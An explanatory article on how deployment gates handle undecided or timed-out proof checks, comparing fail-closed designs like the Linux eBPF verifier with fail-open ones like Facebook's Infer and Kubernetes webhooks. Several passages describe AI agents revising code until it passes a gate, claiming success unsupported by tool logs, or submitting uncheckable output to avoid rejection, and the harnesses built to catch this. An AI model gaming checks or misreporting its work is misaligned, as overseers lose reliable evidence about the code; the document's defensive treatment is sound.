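# Undecided and timed-out proof checks in deployment gates for AI-written code

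## What an undecided result is and why gates cannot avoid them

A deployment gate is an automatic step in a software release pipeline that uses the results of checks on a code change to decide whether to ship or block it. Most gates run tests, which try the program on a few chosen inputs. Some also run a verifier, a program that tries to prove or refute a stated property of the code for all the inputs it covers, such as that an array index stays within the array or that an account balance never goes negative. Projects in cryptography, embedded systems and virtualisation keep such proof checks next to their code. In *Small Harnesses, Default Checks, Limited Coverage*, Kolyakov, Calvo and colleagues (2026) collected 2,005 of them from 24 open-source projects, including the FreeRTOS kernel and the Firecracker virtual machine monitor. They see demand for automatic checking growing as AI systems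 produce code faster.

A proof check may prove a property or refute it, usually by producing an input that breaks it. Any other outcome is an undecided result, whatever the cause. The gate still has to handle the change, so somebody has to choose a rule for undecided results, and engineers disagree about which rule is right.

### From a code change to a verdict

Kolyakov and colleagues illustrate the process with a function that adds one to its input. For every input below 100, the result must equal the input plus one. That requirement is an obligation, meaning one property of one piece of code that the verifier has to prove. A release usually has many obligations. The developer states each one in a harness, a short piece of code (the median in their sample is seven lines). In this example, the harness creates a symbolic input that stands for every possible value, restricts it to values below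 100, calls the function and asserts the expected result.

The verifier then translates the code and property into a logical formula that describes a violation. Let E describe every execution that the check covers and let P be the property. The formula is E ∧ ¬P, which is true when one of those executions violates the property. Many verifiers use an SMT solver to search for values that make the formula true. If the solver finds some, it returns "sat", and the values are a counterexample. If it establishes that there are none, it returns "unsat", and the property holds for every execution that E describes. It can also return "unknown". Certora, whose prover checks smart contracts, compares its tool to a compiler that outputs SMT formulas instead of executables. The tool translates the solver's result back into either a violating call trace or a "Not Violated" verdict, and the gate acts on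 this translated result.

A "proved" result means only that the code satisfies the stated property. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026), a study of proofs that language models write, treats acceptance by the verifier as necessary but as the weakest of three tests, because the verifier Dafny can accept a method whose specification does not constrain its result.

### A true claim that a solver may not settle

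Suppose the obligation is to prove that x³ + y³ never equals z³ when x, y and z are positive integers of any size. The verifier negates the claim and gives the solver four constraints: x > 0, y > 0, z > 0 and x³ + y³ = z³. No such numbers exist, by Fermat's Last Theorem for exponent 3. *Formalising Fermat's Last Theorem for Exponent 3 in Lean* (Monticone, 2024) sets out a proof for Lean, a proof assistant in which a small trusted kernel checks every step. The proof uses a larger number system that contains the complex cube roots of 1. Nothing in particular leads a general solver to use that system. It can try values indefinitely, but no number of failed tries proves that there is no solution.

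What the user then sees depends on how the script treats "unknown". Wayne's *Some Silly Z3 Scripts I Wrote* introduced the SMT solver Z3 with a small theorem prover that printed "Theorem true" whenever the solver's answer was anything other than "sat". In a Hacker News thread of the same title (azhenley, 2026), a commenter ran the cubes through the script with a timeout of 600 milliseconds, jokingly announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and added that a smaller timeout made it faster. Wayne fixed the bug on 26 February 2026 by adding a separate branch for "unknown". A deployment gate with the original two-way test would ship every change whose check timed out and log each one as proved.

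Competition records show the same difficulty. SMT-LIB, the public library of solver problems, includes a sum-of-three-cubes puzzle in a 625-byte file, *STC_0491.smt2*. The correct answer is "unsat", but every solver on record for it in the annual SMT competition from 2022 to 2025 returned "unknown". Most ran to the limit of about 1,200 seconds, while one, SMTInterpol, stopped by itself in under half a second. If the target sum is the 491 in the file name, as seems likely, the problem has a proof of a few lines that none of these solvers found. A cube leaves remainder 0, 1 or 8 when divided by 9, so the sum of three cubes can never leave remainder 5, and 491 does.

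### Why no verifier can always answer

Better solvers will settle more obligations, but no verifier can settle all of them. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program P, whether P eventually halts. Now imagine a verifier that always finishes and never gives a wrong answer. Take any P that can stop only by returning normally, and write a new program around it:

```
run P
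assert false
```

The imagined verifier must either prove or refute the claim that the assertion never fails. If P runs forever, execution never reaches the assertion, so the verifier returns "proved". If P halts, the assertion fails, so the verifier returns "refuted". Such a verifier cannot exist, because it would decide whether any given P halts, which Turing showed to be impossible.

No verifier for a general programming language can correctly answer yes or no for every program. For some programs, it must run forever, which a gate turns into a timeout, return "unknown", or give a wrong answer. Most type checkers always finish, but they reject some programs that would have run correctly. They have no undecided verdict because their designers chose to treat "could not show it safe" as a rejection.

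The theorem is about programs in general and does not show that any particular change is impossible to prove. A team that writes simple code and states its properties well may see few undecided results, but it still needs a rule for handling them.

Undecidability also appears in ordinary formulas. *Arithmetic Reasoning in Z3*, a set of notes from the Z3 developers, lists nonlinear integer arithmetic, in which variables can be multiplied together, as undecidable. The cubes are an example. Gadgil, Gupta and Nair (2026) note in *SeQLean* that it is also undecidable whether two SQL database queries always return the same rows. Alfred Tarski proved that polynomial arithmetic over the real numbers is decidable, but Jovanović (2026) shows in *Nonlinear Arithmetic with SMTLIB Division is Undecidable* that the version in the solvers' standard is not. The standard treats division by zero as an unspecified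 function, which gives enough freedom to encode integer problems in real arithmetic.

A real computer has finitely many states, so a verifier could in principle go through all of them and always answer. The claim about the cubes even becomes false in unsigned 64-bit arithmetic, where results wrap round at 2⁶⁴. With x = y = z = 2²², each cube is 2⁶⁶, which wraps to 0, and 0 + 0 = 0. But three 64-bit variables have 2¹⁹² combinations, about 6 × 10⁵⁷, and a program with one kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible memory states. Solvers avoid going through them one at a time by reasoning about many values together, which often works very well but does not remove the worst case. The Z3 notes place fixed-width arithmetic in NEXPTIME, a complexity class in which the work can grow exponentially with the size of the formula.

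Even finite problems can time out. In *The Illusion of Safety*, Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues (2026) ran the verifier ESBMC on 8,918 C++ programs, mostly AI-written, with every loop limited to ten iterations. ESBMC timed out after 60 seconds on 3,036 of them.

### Causes of an undecided result

Theory explains only part of what lands in the undecided pile. Some of it comes from parsers, missing files and checks that nobody started.

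| Cause | What happened | What might produce an answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Budget exhausted | The search was still running when it hit its limit on time, memory or solver steps | A larger budget |
| Search finished without a proof | The verifier tried every strategy it has and stopped | A stronger prover, an extra lemma, a fuller specification |
| Unsupported construct or parse error | The verifier never turned the code into a formula | An edit to the code, or a better front end |
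| Infrastructure failure | A crash, a missing file or a lost machine ended the run | A repair and a rerun |
| Check never run | No result exists for this version of the code | Running the check |

Solvers often report why they returned "unknown". The solver cvc5 has a fixed list of explanations, *UnknownExplanation*, with separate entries for a time limit, a resource limit, a memory limit, an incomplete procedure and an unsupported feature. A gate that stores only the word "unknown" discards the reason.

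SeQLean shows why it is worth keeping. The system takes two SQL translations of the same plain-language question, both from a language model, and tries to prove in Lean that they return the same rows on every possible database. Gadgil and colleagues sorted each attempt into one of these classes:

- PROVED: Lean accepted a proof.
- UNPROVED: the prover ran every strategy it has, stopped by itself and closed nothing.
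- UNSUPPORTED SYNTAX: the queries never became a Lean goal, because some construct lies outside the grammar.
- ELAB-TIMEOUT: the budget ran out while the system was still turning SQL into a goal.
- PROVE-TIMEOUT: a goal existed, and the prover was still searching when the budget ran out.

The system counts refutations separately and never infers one from a failed proof. It marks a pair of queries REFUTED only when it has a concrete database on which the two queries differ and Lean's kernel confirms the difference. The full system, which includes a language-model step that proposes proofs, was tested on 397 query pairs from the optimiser of the Calcite database framework. Of these, 136 used unsupported syntax, 128 timed out during proof and 21 were left unproved. No pair ran out of budget before the system turned it into a goal to prove.

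PROVE-TIMEOUT and UNPROVED both leave a well-formed question unanswered, but they call for different responses. A timeout cuts the search off, so a larger budget might still yield a proof, although twenty minutes achieved little on the three-cubes puzzle. An UNPROVED search has already ended, so running the same prover for longer would produce the same failure. In an example from Gadgil and colleagues, a query's filter removes nothing because of the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The automatic prover reduces the problem correctly but then stops because its library lacks the fact it needs. Once a person supplies that one lemma, the prover finishes.

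Confusing the two causes can also create faults inside the tools. A fix in Libre-Chip's copy of the Z3 source code describes a parallel solver that treated every "unknown" as a sign that it had reached its search limit. When the cause was instead an incomplete procedure, the solver kept rechecking the same case and getting the same answer until it timed out. The user saw a timeout, but allowing more time would only have led to more repetitions.

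A verifier's result can also be mislabeled when it is reported. In SeQLean's tests, one kind of timeout made the Lean process exit with the same error status as a syntax problem. Sorting by exit status alone would have counted 82 Calcite timeouts as unsupported syntax and led readers to work on the parser. Solvers can also run past their time limits. According to cvc5's *Resource limits*, this may happen with a per-check limit when a long subroutine does not report its progress.

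Even a small unsupported construct can leave a check undecided. Kani, a verifier for the Rust language, reports a property as UNDETERMINED when the code passes through inline assembly, even a single instruction that does nothing. In the study by Mahmud and colleagues, two thirds of ESBMC's parse errors came from one line, which includes a catch-all header popular in programming contests. The header conflicts with ESBMC's own models of the standard library. Increasing the verifier's budget does not fix these failures, and they provide almost no information about whether the program is correct.

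Logs tend to mix infrastructure failures with other messages. In a log from the University of Freiburg (2024), "Solver said unknown" appears alongside a notice that concurrent programs are unsupported and a message about a missing configuration file.

A check that never ran leaves less evidence than any other undecided result. Mahmud and colleagues also used sanitizers, tools that watch a running program for memory errors. These produced no results for 3,956 programs, because 673 did not compile and the other 3,283 belonged to tasks without public tests. An old result can also be equivalent to a missing one. In *SemaPLC* (2026), a system for AI-written code that controls industrial machines, any change to the implementation cancels all earlier verdicts, so nobody has to rely on the AI agent's guess about which checks its edit affected. *Improving Analytic Constants via Interpretable AI-Guided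 Lean Proof Refinement* (2026) describes a less strict gate for AI-written Lean proofs. If a candidate is older than one of the gate's checks, the gate records that check as SKIPPED and proceeds. The overall outcome can only be PASS or FAIL, so it does not show that a check was skipped.

Even with a perfect record of causes, a gate could not determine whether the code is right. AdaCore's *How to Investigate Unproved Checks* lists six possible reasons why GNATprove, the company's verifier for the Ada language, may leave a check unproved: the code may be wrong, the assertion may be wrong, the program may lack assertions that the proof needs, the verifier's model may be too limited, the prover may have timed out, or the prover may not be "smart enough". A developer who sees only an unproved check cannot tell which reason applies without further work.

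### Why a bounded proof is not a full proof

A common way to avoid undecided results is to limit what the checker must prove. A bounded model checker such as Kani or ESBMC can unroll each loop a set number of times and look for violations only up to that depth. If it finds none, the result is a bounded proof. Kani's *Loops, unwinding, and bounds* notes that a proof for sizes up to 10 does not rule out a bug that needs size 11.

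Gadgil and colleagues compare two queries, one that returns every group with at least three rows and one that returns nothing. A bounded checker that allows two rows per table reports the queries as equivalent, which is correct for tables of that size because no group can have three rows. When the checker allows three rows, it reports that the queries differ. Gadgil and colleagues conclude that a bounded verdict is a different statement from a proof, and that it is unsound to read it as a weaker proof.

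A bounded proof is a full proof for its harness's inputs and assumptions if every loop ends within the bound. Kani checks this by adding an unwinding assertion to each loop. If one of these assertions fails, many of the other properties in the same run become undetermined, so Kani's documentation calls results sound only when every unwinding assertion passes. Users can switch unwinding assertions off. Mahmud and colleagues ran ESBMC without them, so a SUCCESS verdict in their study means only that no violation occurs within ten iterations of each loop.

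Kolyakov and colleagues found that 54% of the proof checks they studied configure loop bounds, and they warn that bounds set too low exclude executions with real defects. If a gate receives a proof bounded at depth ten without a passing unwinding assertion, the accurate record is "proved up to depth ten" for the bounded obligation and "undecided" for the full one. Recording only "proved" hides that the full obligation is undecided.

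### The gate as a function

A gate can be defined as a function from three verdicts (proved, refuted, undecided) to actions. For a single obligation, there is little dispute that "proved" should let the change ship and "refuted" should block it. Policies differ in the action they assign to "undecided".

- Under a fail-closed policy, an undecided result blocks the change.
- Under a fail-open policy, an undecided result lets the change through.
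- Under escalation, the undecided case goes to a further check, such as a larger budget, another prover or a person.
- Under an author-proof policy, whoever wrote the code, human or AI system, must supply a proof that a checker accepts.

Teams can combine any of these with waivers, in which a named person decides to ship despite an undecided or failed check and records that decision.

A gate with three verdicts may still have none that fits a prover timeout. *Bounded Loops* (2026), a design for controlling AI agents, gives its gates the verdicts PASS, REJECT and INCAPACITY, where INCAPACITY means that the gate could not make a judgment. It allows that verdict only when the gate was called incorrectly or when a reference file outside the worker's control is missing or unreadable. An empty or malformed file from the worker does not qualify, on the ground that "nothing to check" is itself a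 finding. This rule prevents an AI agent from avoiding rejection by submitting something uncheckable. But when a prover times out, the gate has not established whether the condition holds, so neither PASS nor REJECT fits, and the rule does not allow INCAPACITY. A gate that runs proofs would need a third verdict broad enough to cover timeouts.

Escalation and author proofs can also end undecided, because the larger budget can run out and the author's proof may never arrive. *Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding* (2026) describes a pipeline that runs three verifiers on AI-written code and returns the failures they report to the code generator as repair instructions. The pipeline treats both a deadlock with a counterexample and a proof method that merely failed as problems to fix. The loop stops when every check passes or after a maximum number of attempts. If it reaches the maximum, the gate may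 still have an undecided result and must then either ship the change or block it.

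## The case for blocking undecided code

The argument for a fail-closed gate comes from computer security. In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight principles for systems that control access to stored data, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. One of them, fail-safe defaults, is to "base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion", an idea they credit to E. Glaser in 1965. Under this principle, the system refuses access unless a rule grants it. Granting access by default is safe only if the designers have thought of every reason to refuse.

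The two designs also differ in how easily people notice their mistakes. If a system wrongly refuses people, they complain and somebody fixes it, but if it wrongly admits people, ordinary use doesn't reveal the error because, as Saltzer and Schroeder point out, ordinary users rarely try improper ways in.

In a deployment gate, the code change takes the place of the user and the production system takes the place of the data. A proof is a positive reason to let the change in, but an "unknown" result is not, since both correct and faulty code can produce it. On the fail-closed view, the author has to show that the code is safe, and the gate may block undecided code without anyone having to show that it is dangerous.

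Supporters also argue that blocking undecided code gives authors a reason to write code that the verifier can handle, with short functions, loops with an obvious limit, and bounds checks close to the accesses they protect. This argument is strongest when someone other than the author chooses the property to be proved, because an author who writes the specification can get a proof by weakening it instead of improving the code.

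### How the Linux kernel blocks undecided programs

The Linux kernel follows this policy with eBPF, which lets people run their own programs inside the kernel to process network traffic, enforce security rules or monitor performance. Kernel code can overwrite almost any memory on the machine, so a bad pointer in an eBPF program could crash the machine or expose its data. Before loading a program, the kernel runs the eBPF verifier, which must establish that the program uses memory safely and terminates on every input. The kernel sets these properties, so the program's author cannot weaken them.

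This gate runs when a program loads rather than in a release pipeline, and the kernel either loads the program or refuses it. It refuses programs that certainly break a rule, as well as those that the verifier could not finish checking or could not show to be safe. The verifier resembles most type checkers in this respect.

The Linux kernel documentation's *eBPF verifier* page describes how the verifier checks a program in two steps. The first step checks the program's overall structure and rejects, for example, unreachable instructions. The page still describes this step as banning loops, but the current verifier accepts loops that it can follow to an end. In the second step, the verifier starts at the first instruction and follows every possible path, simulating each instruction and recording its effect on the registers and the stack.

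For each register, the verifier records whether the program has written to it and whether it holds a pointer or a plain number. For a number, it also tracks the smallest and largest possible values and any bits whose values are certain. Branches narrow these possibilities. For example, if the program tests whether a number is greater than 8, the smallest possible value is 9 on the branch where the test is true, and the largest is 8 on the branch where it is false.

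Suppose an eBPF program reads bytes 12 and 13 of a network packet. The packet might be shorter than 14 bytes, so the verifier rejects the read unless the program first compares the packet's start plus 14 with the packet's end. On the branch where the packet is long enough, the verifier marks the first 14 bytes as safe to read. eBPF programmers learn to write this comparison, as the incentive argument predicts.

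A program with many branches can have too many paths for the verifier to follow each one to the end. When the verifier returns to an instruction, it compares the current state of the registers and stack with the states it recorded there earlier. If one of those states passed and covers every possibility in the current one, the verifier skips the rest of the path.

According to the Linux kernel documentation's *BPF Design Q&A*, the kernel's BPF verifier explores at most one million instructions per program, and a program loaded by an unprivileged user may contain at most 4,096. A verifier log in Sun's *bpf: Introduce proof-based verifier enhancement* (2025), a set of proposed kernel patches, shows the same limit of one million. The verifier also limits successive branches, nested calls, stored states per instruction and the number of shared data tables. According to the kernel documentation,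 the only way to find out whether a program will pass is to try to load it.

The limit applies to instructions explored, so an instruction counts again on every path that reaches it. In *BPF verifier complexity limit*, a small demonstration by a single developer, viveksb007 (2026) compiled the same logic in two ways. The version that copied a helper function into each place that uses it had 38 instructions, and the verifier gave up after exploring 1,000,001. Keeping the helper as a separate function increased the program to 43 instructions, but the verifier accepted it after exploring 6,742.

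### Safe programs that the verifier rejects

Some rejections have nothing to do with the budget. Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte (2026), in *Keel*, give an example in which a program writes two records of recent function calls, one after the other, into an 800-byte buffer. In simplified form it reads:

```
usize = bpf_get_stack(ctx, raw_data, 800)
if (usize < 0) return 0
ksize = bpf_get_stack(ctx, raw_data + usize, 800 - usize)
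```

The first call writes at most 800 bytes and returns the number written, *usize*. The second call starts at that position and may write at most 800 − *usize* bytes, so it ends no later than byte *usize* + (800 − *usize*) = 800, and the program is safe.

The verifier records a separate range for each number. The starting position and the length each lie in [0, 800], so their sum lies in [0, 1600]. These ranges don't record that a late start always goes with a short length. The verifier therefore can't rule out a write up to byte 1600, and it rejects the program. Raising the limit to a billion instructions wouldn't change the result, because the analysis has already finished by then.

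It is hard to measure how often the verifier rejects safe programs, because most collections of eBPF programs consist of programs that already pass. In *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2025) searched the change histories of popular projects, including the networking system Cilium, for changes that developers made to get past the verifier. They analysed 72 and found that the original program was safe in every case. This shows that experienced teams do meet false rejections, but it doesn't give a rate, because the study selected changes that worked around the verifier.

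Zheng, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections*, gathered 936 reports of rejections from Stack Overflow, GitHub and the kernel's own tests, and reproduced 235 of the rejections on a recent kernel. In 191 cases the developer's repair changed the program's source, and Zheng and colleagues count these as program bugs. The source was correct in the other 44 cases (19%), which developers repaired in the compiler (18), the environment (14) or the verifier (12).

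The 19% is a share of rejections, and the share of safe programs that the verifier rejects could be much higher or lower. Even the share of rejections is uncertain in both directions. The kernel's tests include many programs written to fail, which raises the proportion of real bugs. But developers also change the source when they rewrite safe code to get past the verifier, as in the 72 cases that Jia and colleagues found, so some of the 191 "bugs" may have been safe programs. The sample also leaves out false rejections that newer kernels have fixed.

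### Making the verifier more precise

A team can keep a fail-closed policy and reduce its cost by giving the verifier better ways to prove things. Sun's patches, posted in November 2025 as a request for comments, do this with a system called the eBPF Certificate Framework (BCF). When the ordinary verifier is about to reject a program, BCF makes one more attempt:

1. The kernel goes back along the current path and writes down exactly how the program computed the value in question.
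2. It builds the formula for a violation, P ∧ ¬C, where P here describes the path and C is the safety condition.
3. A program outside the kernel passes the formula to the solver cvc5. If cvc5 finds it unsatisfiable, it produces a proof.
4. A checker of about 5,000 lines inside the kernel goes through the proof step by step. If the proof is valid, the verifier continues with the more precise information.

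If no valid proof arrives, the kernel still rejects the program. The solver does the difficult search, but the kernel does not have to rely on the solver being correct.

In one of Sun's examples, a program takes a random number and copies its sign bit into all 32 positions, which gives 0 or −1. A bitwise AND with −134 then leaves 0 or −134. A later branch runs only if the value is −136, so it can never run. The ordinary verifier tracks ranges and known bits, which do not exclude −136, so it follows the branch, finds an instruction that reads an uninitialised register, and rejects the program. With BCF, cvc5 produced a 715-step proof that the branch is unreachable, and the kernel accepted it.

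Sun's version accepted 403 (79%) of a collection of 512 programs that the verifier had previously rejected. The largest proofs, at 8.4 megabytes, took less than about three seconds to check. These results are good for a collection built around false rejections, but they do not predict how many rejections an ordinary developer would avoid.

A smaller change avoids the solver. *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (2026) relies on the verifier describing each number both by a range and by its known bits. If no number fits both descriptions, no execution can reach that point, and the modified verifier drops the path. It accepted five safe programs with unreachable branches that the standard verifier rejects. The two verifiers agreed on all 5,563 other test configurations, including 1,514 kernel tests that a correct verifier must reject, so the change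 introduced no known errors but also removed no false rejections beyond the five examples. Of those configurations, 2,229 came from Cilium's own tests, which probably contain few false rejections because Cilium's developers keep adjusting their code until it passes.

More precision usually means more code that the kernel has to trust. While formalising BCF's proof checker, Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in it. Some of its rewriting rules were mathematically wrong, and some proof steps accepted whatever conclusion the user supplied. They showed that a forged proof could get an unsafe program past a safety check. Fail-safe defaults don't protect against this, because the gate has received what looks like a good reason to allow the program.

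Saltzer and Schroeder warn about this in their principle of economy of mechanism, which says the protective part should be small and simple enough to inspect line by line. Cai and colleagues went further and wrote a replacement checker, Keel, with a machine-checked proof that it accepts a certificate only if the formula is unsatisfiable. On 1,891 test certificates, Keel accepted all those that BCF's checker accepted, plus 16 valid ones that BCF's checker refused, and it rejected the forgeries. It also ran 1.3 times as fast in total. The guarantee still depends on the eBPF verifier building the right formula and on the C compiler, among other things.

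BCF runs the solver when a program loads, while in related designs the author's tools produce the proof in advance. One such design, listed in the programme of the Linux Plumbers Conference (2026), uses a deliberately restricted proof format for eBPF.

### Blocking undecided work by AI agents

An AI agent can revise its code many times in the time a person needs for one attempt. Repeated revision against a gate tends to produce code that gets whichever verdict lets it ship, and under a fail-closed policy only a "proved" verdict lets code ship. Supporters of blocking therefore consider the policy more important for AI-written code than for code written by people.

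*SemaPLC*, the system for industrial control code discussed earlier, applies a fail-closed rule to an agent's claim that its work is finished. The agent writes the code, but the surrounding software, called the harness, determines whether the task is complete. The harness requires a review against the specification, a successful compilation and tests on a running controller. If any check fails, or if the evidence is missing or inconclusive, the harness treats the task as incomplete.

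The harness also compares every result the agent reports with the log of the tools it used. If the log does not confirm a claimed success, the harness records the check as "unchecked". The agent may try to repair each failing check at most twice, and editing the code does not reset that count. When no repair attempts remain, or the overall budget runs out, the harness returns the task as incomplete instead of accepting the code, and lists the unresolved checks for an engineer.

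On 117 small programming tasks, an average of 72.6% of SemaPLC's programs passed an independent formal verifier across seven language models, compared with 63.9% for the best of three earlier systems. To pass, a program had to satisfy at least 80% of its properties, with inconclusive properties counted as unsatisfied. The result is encouraging but does not isolate the effect of the completion rule, because SemaPLC also gives its agent extra tools and written guidance, and the systems had different budgets. The harness's own checks are also weaker than proofs, since the runtime tests cover only chosen scenarios and the agent itself does the specification review.

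A fail-closed gate can perform very badly when its verifier does not suit the code. In a separate set of 1,293 programs from SemaPLC, 32 used timers. The same independent verifier reached no conclusion on any of the 174 properties of those 32 programs, mainly because it did not support the patterns involved or could not translate them. Among programs with neither timers nor real-number variables, 24% of properties were inconclusive. A factory that used this verifier as a fail-closed gate would have blocked all 32 timer programs, whether or not they were correct.

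### What a blocked author can do

The main objection to blocking is that it stops safe code. Supporters accept this but reply that authors can rewrite the code in a form the verifier can handle, simplify it, or get a higher resource limit for the check.

Rewriting works often enough that large eBPF projects depend on it, but it does not always produce better code. Jia and colleagues describe how Cilium's developers resorted to inline assembly, which is harder to read than the C it replaced, to get a safe program accepted. The developers of BMC, a cache that runs inside the kernel, had to split it into seven programs that call one another. Both teams responded to the incentive, but their changes suited one particular verifier and made the code harder to follow.

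Authors also need to know what to rewrite. The kernel's error message shows where the verifier stopped, which may be far from where the program lost the information that the proof needed. Zheng and colleagues found that 47% of rejections returned only a generic "invalid argument" code, and that the most common message template covered nine root causes. They built a tool, bpfix, that uses the verifier's log to find where the information was lost, and tested it by giving language models 75 broken programs to repair. On the first attempt, Qwen3.6 27B repaired 22 with the raw log and 38 with bpfix's explanation. GLM 5.2 repaired 28 with the log and 38 with the explanation. Stronger models would probably do better, but the gain from a clearer message suggests that when a gate blocks code, the rejection should include an explanation of the cause.

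Simplifying the code is a better answer when the check has run out of budget. *Did you know? eBPF program size limit* (2023) says most eBPF programs are small enough never to reach the limit, and viveksb007's demonstration shows that programs that do reach it can often be reorganised. But a controller that must wait ten seconds before opening a valve needs a timer, and if the verifier cannot handle timers, simplifying the code will not make it pass.

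Kernel developers have also tried the larger budget. Starovoitov (2019), in *bpf: increase complexity limit and maximum program size*, raised the limit on explored instructions from 131,072 to one million, after speed improvements let the verifier process a million instructions in about a tenth of a second on a typical machine. The patch describes how people had coped with the old limits. Some wrote scripts that compiled a program, tried to load it and, if that failed, reduced the program's work and tried again. Adding instructions, even debugging statements, sometimes made the verifier accept a program, while removing code made it reject one. These programmers were learning the verifier's quirks, which did not necessarily make their code easier to prove.

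A larger budget would not help with the 800-byte buffer or the industrial timers. The budget also can't grow indefinitely. eBPF Docs explains that the verifier has limits partly to prevent programs from keeping it running forever.

Under a fail-closed policy, a verifier upgrade would also block code that has run safely for years if the new version could no longer prove it safe. The kernel's developers guard against this by promising that future versions will accept every program that earlier versions accepted. That promise does not cover compiler changes, which caused 18 of the 44 false rejections that Zheng and colleagues classified. Few ordinary verifiers come with such a promise, so a team that adopts blocking should rerun its existing proofs before it upgrades.

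### When the blocked change is an urgent fix

All of these responses take time. Suppose attackers are exploiting a flaw in a running service, and the proposed fix adds a length check inside a complicated loop. The tests pass, but the proof check times out. Restructuring the loop might take a week and could introduce new mistakes, and a longer run might not finish either. While the gate blocks the fix, the vulnerable version stays in production.

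Fail-safe defaults depend on refusal leaving the system in a safe state. It usually does when the kernel refuses a new eBPF program, because the kernel keeps running as it did before. It does not when the program would have filtered out an attack, or when the refused code is a fix to code already in use. Blocking a fix keeps an old version with a known flaw in use instead of a new version whose safety is unproved. Which version is the better choice depends on how likely each is to fail and how much harm a failure would do. If the old version never had a proof of the same property either, blocking the fix still leaves unproved code in production.

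A fail-closed gate can allow a waiver, under which a named person ships a fix with an undecided check, records the check and becomes responsible for settling it later. The eBPF verifier has no waiver for a rejected program. An administrator who urgently needs the function can instead write it as a kernel module, which has full access to the kernel and bypasses the verifier.

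## The case for letting undecided code through

Most teams that add a proof check already test their code and review each change, and they can roll back a bad release to the previous version. Supporters of a fail-open policy treat the verifier as a bug finder on top of these safeguards. They argue that when it gives no answer, the change is as safe as those the team was willing to ship before installing it.

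A fail-open gate ships the same changes that the old process would have shipped, except those that the verifier refutes. It therefore cannot let out more faulty code than before, however often the verifier times out. If the verifier always returned "unknown", a fail-open gate would only waste computing time, whereas a fail-closed gate would ship nothing.

Suppose a team has 1,000 changes that passed tests and review, and 20 of them contain a fault. The verifier proves 700 sound changes, refutes 12 faulty ones and leaves 288 undecided, including the other 8 faulty ones. A fail-open gate lets through 8 faulty changes instead of 20 and blocks no sound code. A fail-closed gate would also stop the last 8 faulty changes, but it would block 280 sound ones. Supporters of failing open consider that too many for most software. A fail-open gate would also have let through SemaPLC's 32 timer programs.

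Undecided code that is "as safe as before" can still be less safe than proved code, or even than the average change. In this example, 2.8% of undecided changes are faulty, compared with 2% of all changes, so an undecided result is some evidence of a fault. The argument holds only if the old safeguards stay in place and authors keep writing the same code as before.

### Infer at Facebook

Facebook ran a bug finder of this kind at large scale. Infer analyses Java, Objective-C and C++ code for problems such as null pointers and data races, in which two parts of a program access the same memory at once and at least one of them writes to it. It grew out of academic research on program verification, and Facebook acquired it in 2013 with the startup Monoidics. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (2019), an account by the company's own analysis team, describes what happened when a programmer submitted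 a code change, or "diff", for review:

1. Facebook's build system started Infer on the diff.
2. Infer worked out a summary of what each procedure needs and what it may return, and used that summary wherever other code called the procedure. It did not have to analyse the whole codebase again.
3. It discarded issues that already existed before the change.
4. It posted the new issues as comments in the code-review tool.

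Speed mattered because a late comment would miss the review. *Moving Fast with Software Verification* (Colyer, 2015), which summarizes an earlier paper by the Infer team, gives a target of 10 minutes. To meet it, Infer reused stored results from a nightly analysis of the full Android and iOS code. That analysis could take more than four hours. By 2019, the target was an average of 15 to 20 minutes, including the time to fetch and build the code.

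Facebook's Infer team first ran the tool once a night over the whole Android codebase and assigned 20 to 30 of the resulting issues to developers, who fixed almost none of them. When the team ran the same analysis on each diff instead, the fix rate, meaning the share of reported issues that developers resolved, rose to over 70%. Facebook reported a rate of around 80% when it released Infer as open source. For data races the rate was about 50%. Developers explained that comments during review reached them while they were still thinking about the code and usually concerned something they had just changed.

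These are the company's own figures, and a fix rate does not measure how many bugs Infer missed. Developers left some reported issues unresolved, so a finding did not automatically block a change. That is more permissive than the fail-open policy defined here, which still blocks refuted code.

A tool that reports only problems is fail-open by default. At Facebook, developers saw only comments about problems from Infer. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* does not explain what Infer does when the analysis of one procedure exceeds its limits, but unless Infer posted a notice, developers could not distinguish "no bug found" from "analysis incomplete", and the review went ahead in both cases.

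The team accepted that Infer would miss some bugs. For its data-race detector, RacerD, it proved that, under certain assumptions, a theoretical version of the tool reports only real races, and it gave up the goal of proving that code has none. An alarm from such a tool is good evidence of a bug, but code that raises no alarm may still have races. RacerD still led to more than 2,500 fixes in the year to March 2018, and the only missed races the team observed in the Android code that year were caused by three errors in the analyser itself.

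These accounts are too old to show how Meta, formerly Facebook, uses Infer in 2026. Even then, Facebook was stricter about security. Its tool Zoncolan tracked untrusted data through the website's code and commented directly on the diff when a problem was clear. It sent less certain alarms to an on-call security engineer, who could block the change. The weakest alarms did not delay the change, and security engineers could examine them later in a list covering the whole codebase.

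### Explicit settings in Kubernetes

Kubernetes, which runs software across a group of machines called a cluster, makes operators choose between failing open and failing closed. Every request to change the cluster goes to its API server, which operators can configure to check with a separate service, an admission webhook, before accepting the request. The failurePolicy setting determines what happens if the webhook returns an error or no answer. Under Ignore, the server continues with the request (failing open), and under Fail, it rejects the request (failing closed). If the webhook refuses a request, the server rejects it under either setting.

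According to Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control* for version 1.35, failurePolicy defaults to Fail and also applies when a webhook times out. Operators can set the timeout to between 1 and 30 seconds, and the default is 10. Kubernetes' *Admission Webhook Good Practices*, which covers changes in version 1.37, also gives Fail as the default and warns that it can reject valid requests while a webhook is down.

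The same guide recommends failing open for mutating webhooks, which edit requests, for example by adding a missing setting. It pairs them with a validating check, which accepts or rejects the final version of the request. A mutating webhook can fail open because the validating check still enforces the policy. A proof gate that fails open needs a similar later check, and tests and review can provide one only if they cover the property that the verifier left undecided.

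Failing closed can also turn a small fault into an outage. Egan's *How a simple admission webhook lead to a cluster outage* describes an incident at the consultancy Jetstack, where a misconfigured webhook disrupted a development cluster during an upgrade. As iximiuz Labs' *Lesson in Kubelings* explains, the API server could not get an answer from the webhook, so it rejected the changes needed to restart the webhook. *Custom webhooks*, a guide from the managed Kubernetes provider SysEleven, reports that webhook failures under the Fail policy can congest the API server until unrelated requests time out, including attempts to fix the problem.

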